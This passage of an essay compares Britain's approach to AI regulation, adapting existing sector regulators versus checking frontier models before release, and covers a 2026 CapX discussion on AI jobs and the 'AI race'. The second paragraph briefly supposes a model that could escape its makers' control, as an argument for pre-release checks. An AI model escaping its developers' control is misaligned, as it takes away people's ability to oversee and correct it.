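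They conflict over the most powerful models. Britain began by adapting its existing rules. The medicines regulator can look at an AI system that diagnoses patients, for example, and the financial regulator can look at one that approves loans. Each knows its own field, and the government doesn't need a large new bureaucracy. This arrangement is sensible if the main dangers come from particular uses of AI.

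It leaves a gap if the danger comes from the model itself. A laboratory may spend months training a general model before any hospital or bank uses it, and until then neither regulator has a reason to inspect it. If the model could help someone build a biological weapon, or could escape its makers' control, checks on its later uses would come too late. Even for someone who wants as few rules as possible, the choice of policy therefore depends heavily on how seriously they take the risk of extinction. Rules for hospitals and banks may be enough if the fears are overblown, but otherwise somebody has to examine the models before release.

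British policy has since moved towards the second approach. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, describe how Britain went from adapting existing rules to promising a law on the most powerful systems. They describe Britain as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the United States to deal with the risks, and as a world leader in coordinating work on AI safety. An opponent of the law could reasonably object that promising it creates uncertainty for companies before it protects anyone.

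By 2026 CapX was presenting AI mainly as an opportunity. At the Margaret Thatcher Conference in London, while Colvile still ran the CPS, it recorded a discussion between Louis Mosley, the head of the software company Palantir in Britain, and Tom Westgarth of Fractile. CapX suggested in its introduction that few countries were better placed than Britain to win the AI race, and that Britain had perhaps reached this position "almost accidentally". British AI start-ups had raised £7.8 billion in the first three months of the year, and a fifth of Palantir's staff worked in the country. The danger CapX mentioned was to jobs, in particular a "collar flip" in which baristas' jobs last longer than barristers'. Mosley thought anyone who claimed to be certain about AI's effect on jobs was lying.

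Hinton had also talked about a race in 2023, but he gave it as the reason he expected nobody to stop. The two views can be reconciled. A country with a strong AI industry has laboratories to inspect and something to offer in treaty negotiations, whereas a country without one mostly has to accept what others decide. But every country in the race can reason the same way. If each puts off safety rules until it is ahead, the rules may never come, and a British lead would then have made the country richer without making it safer.
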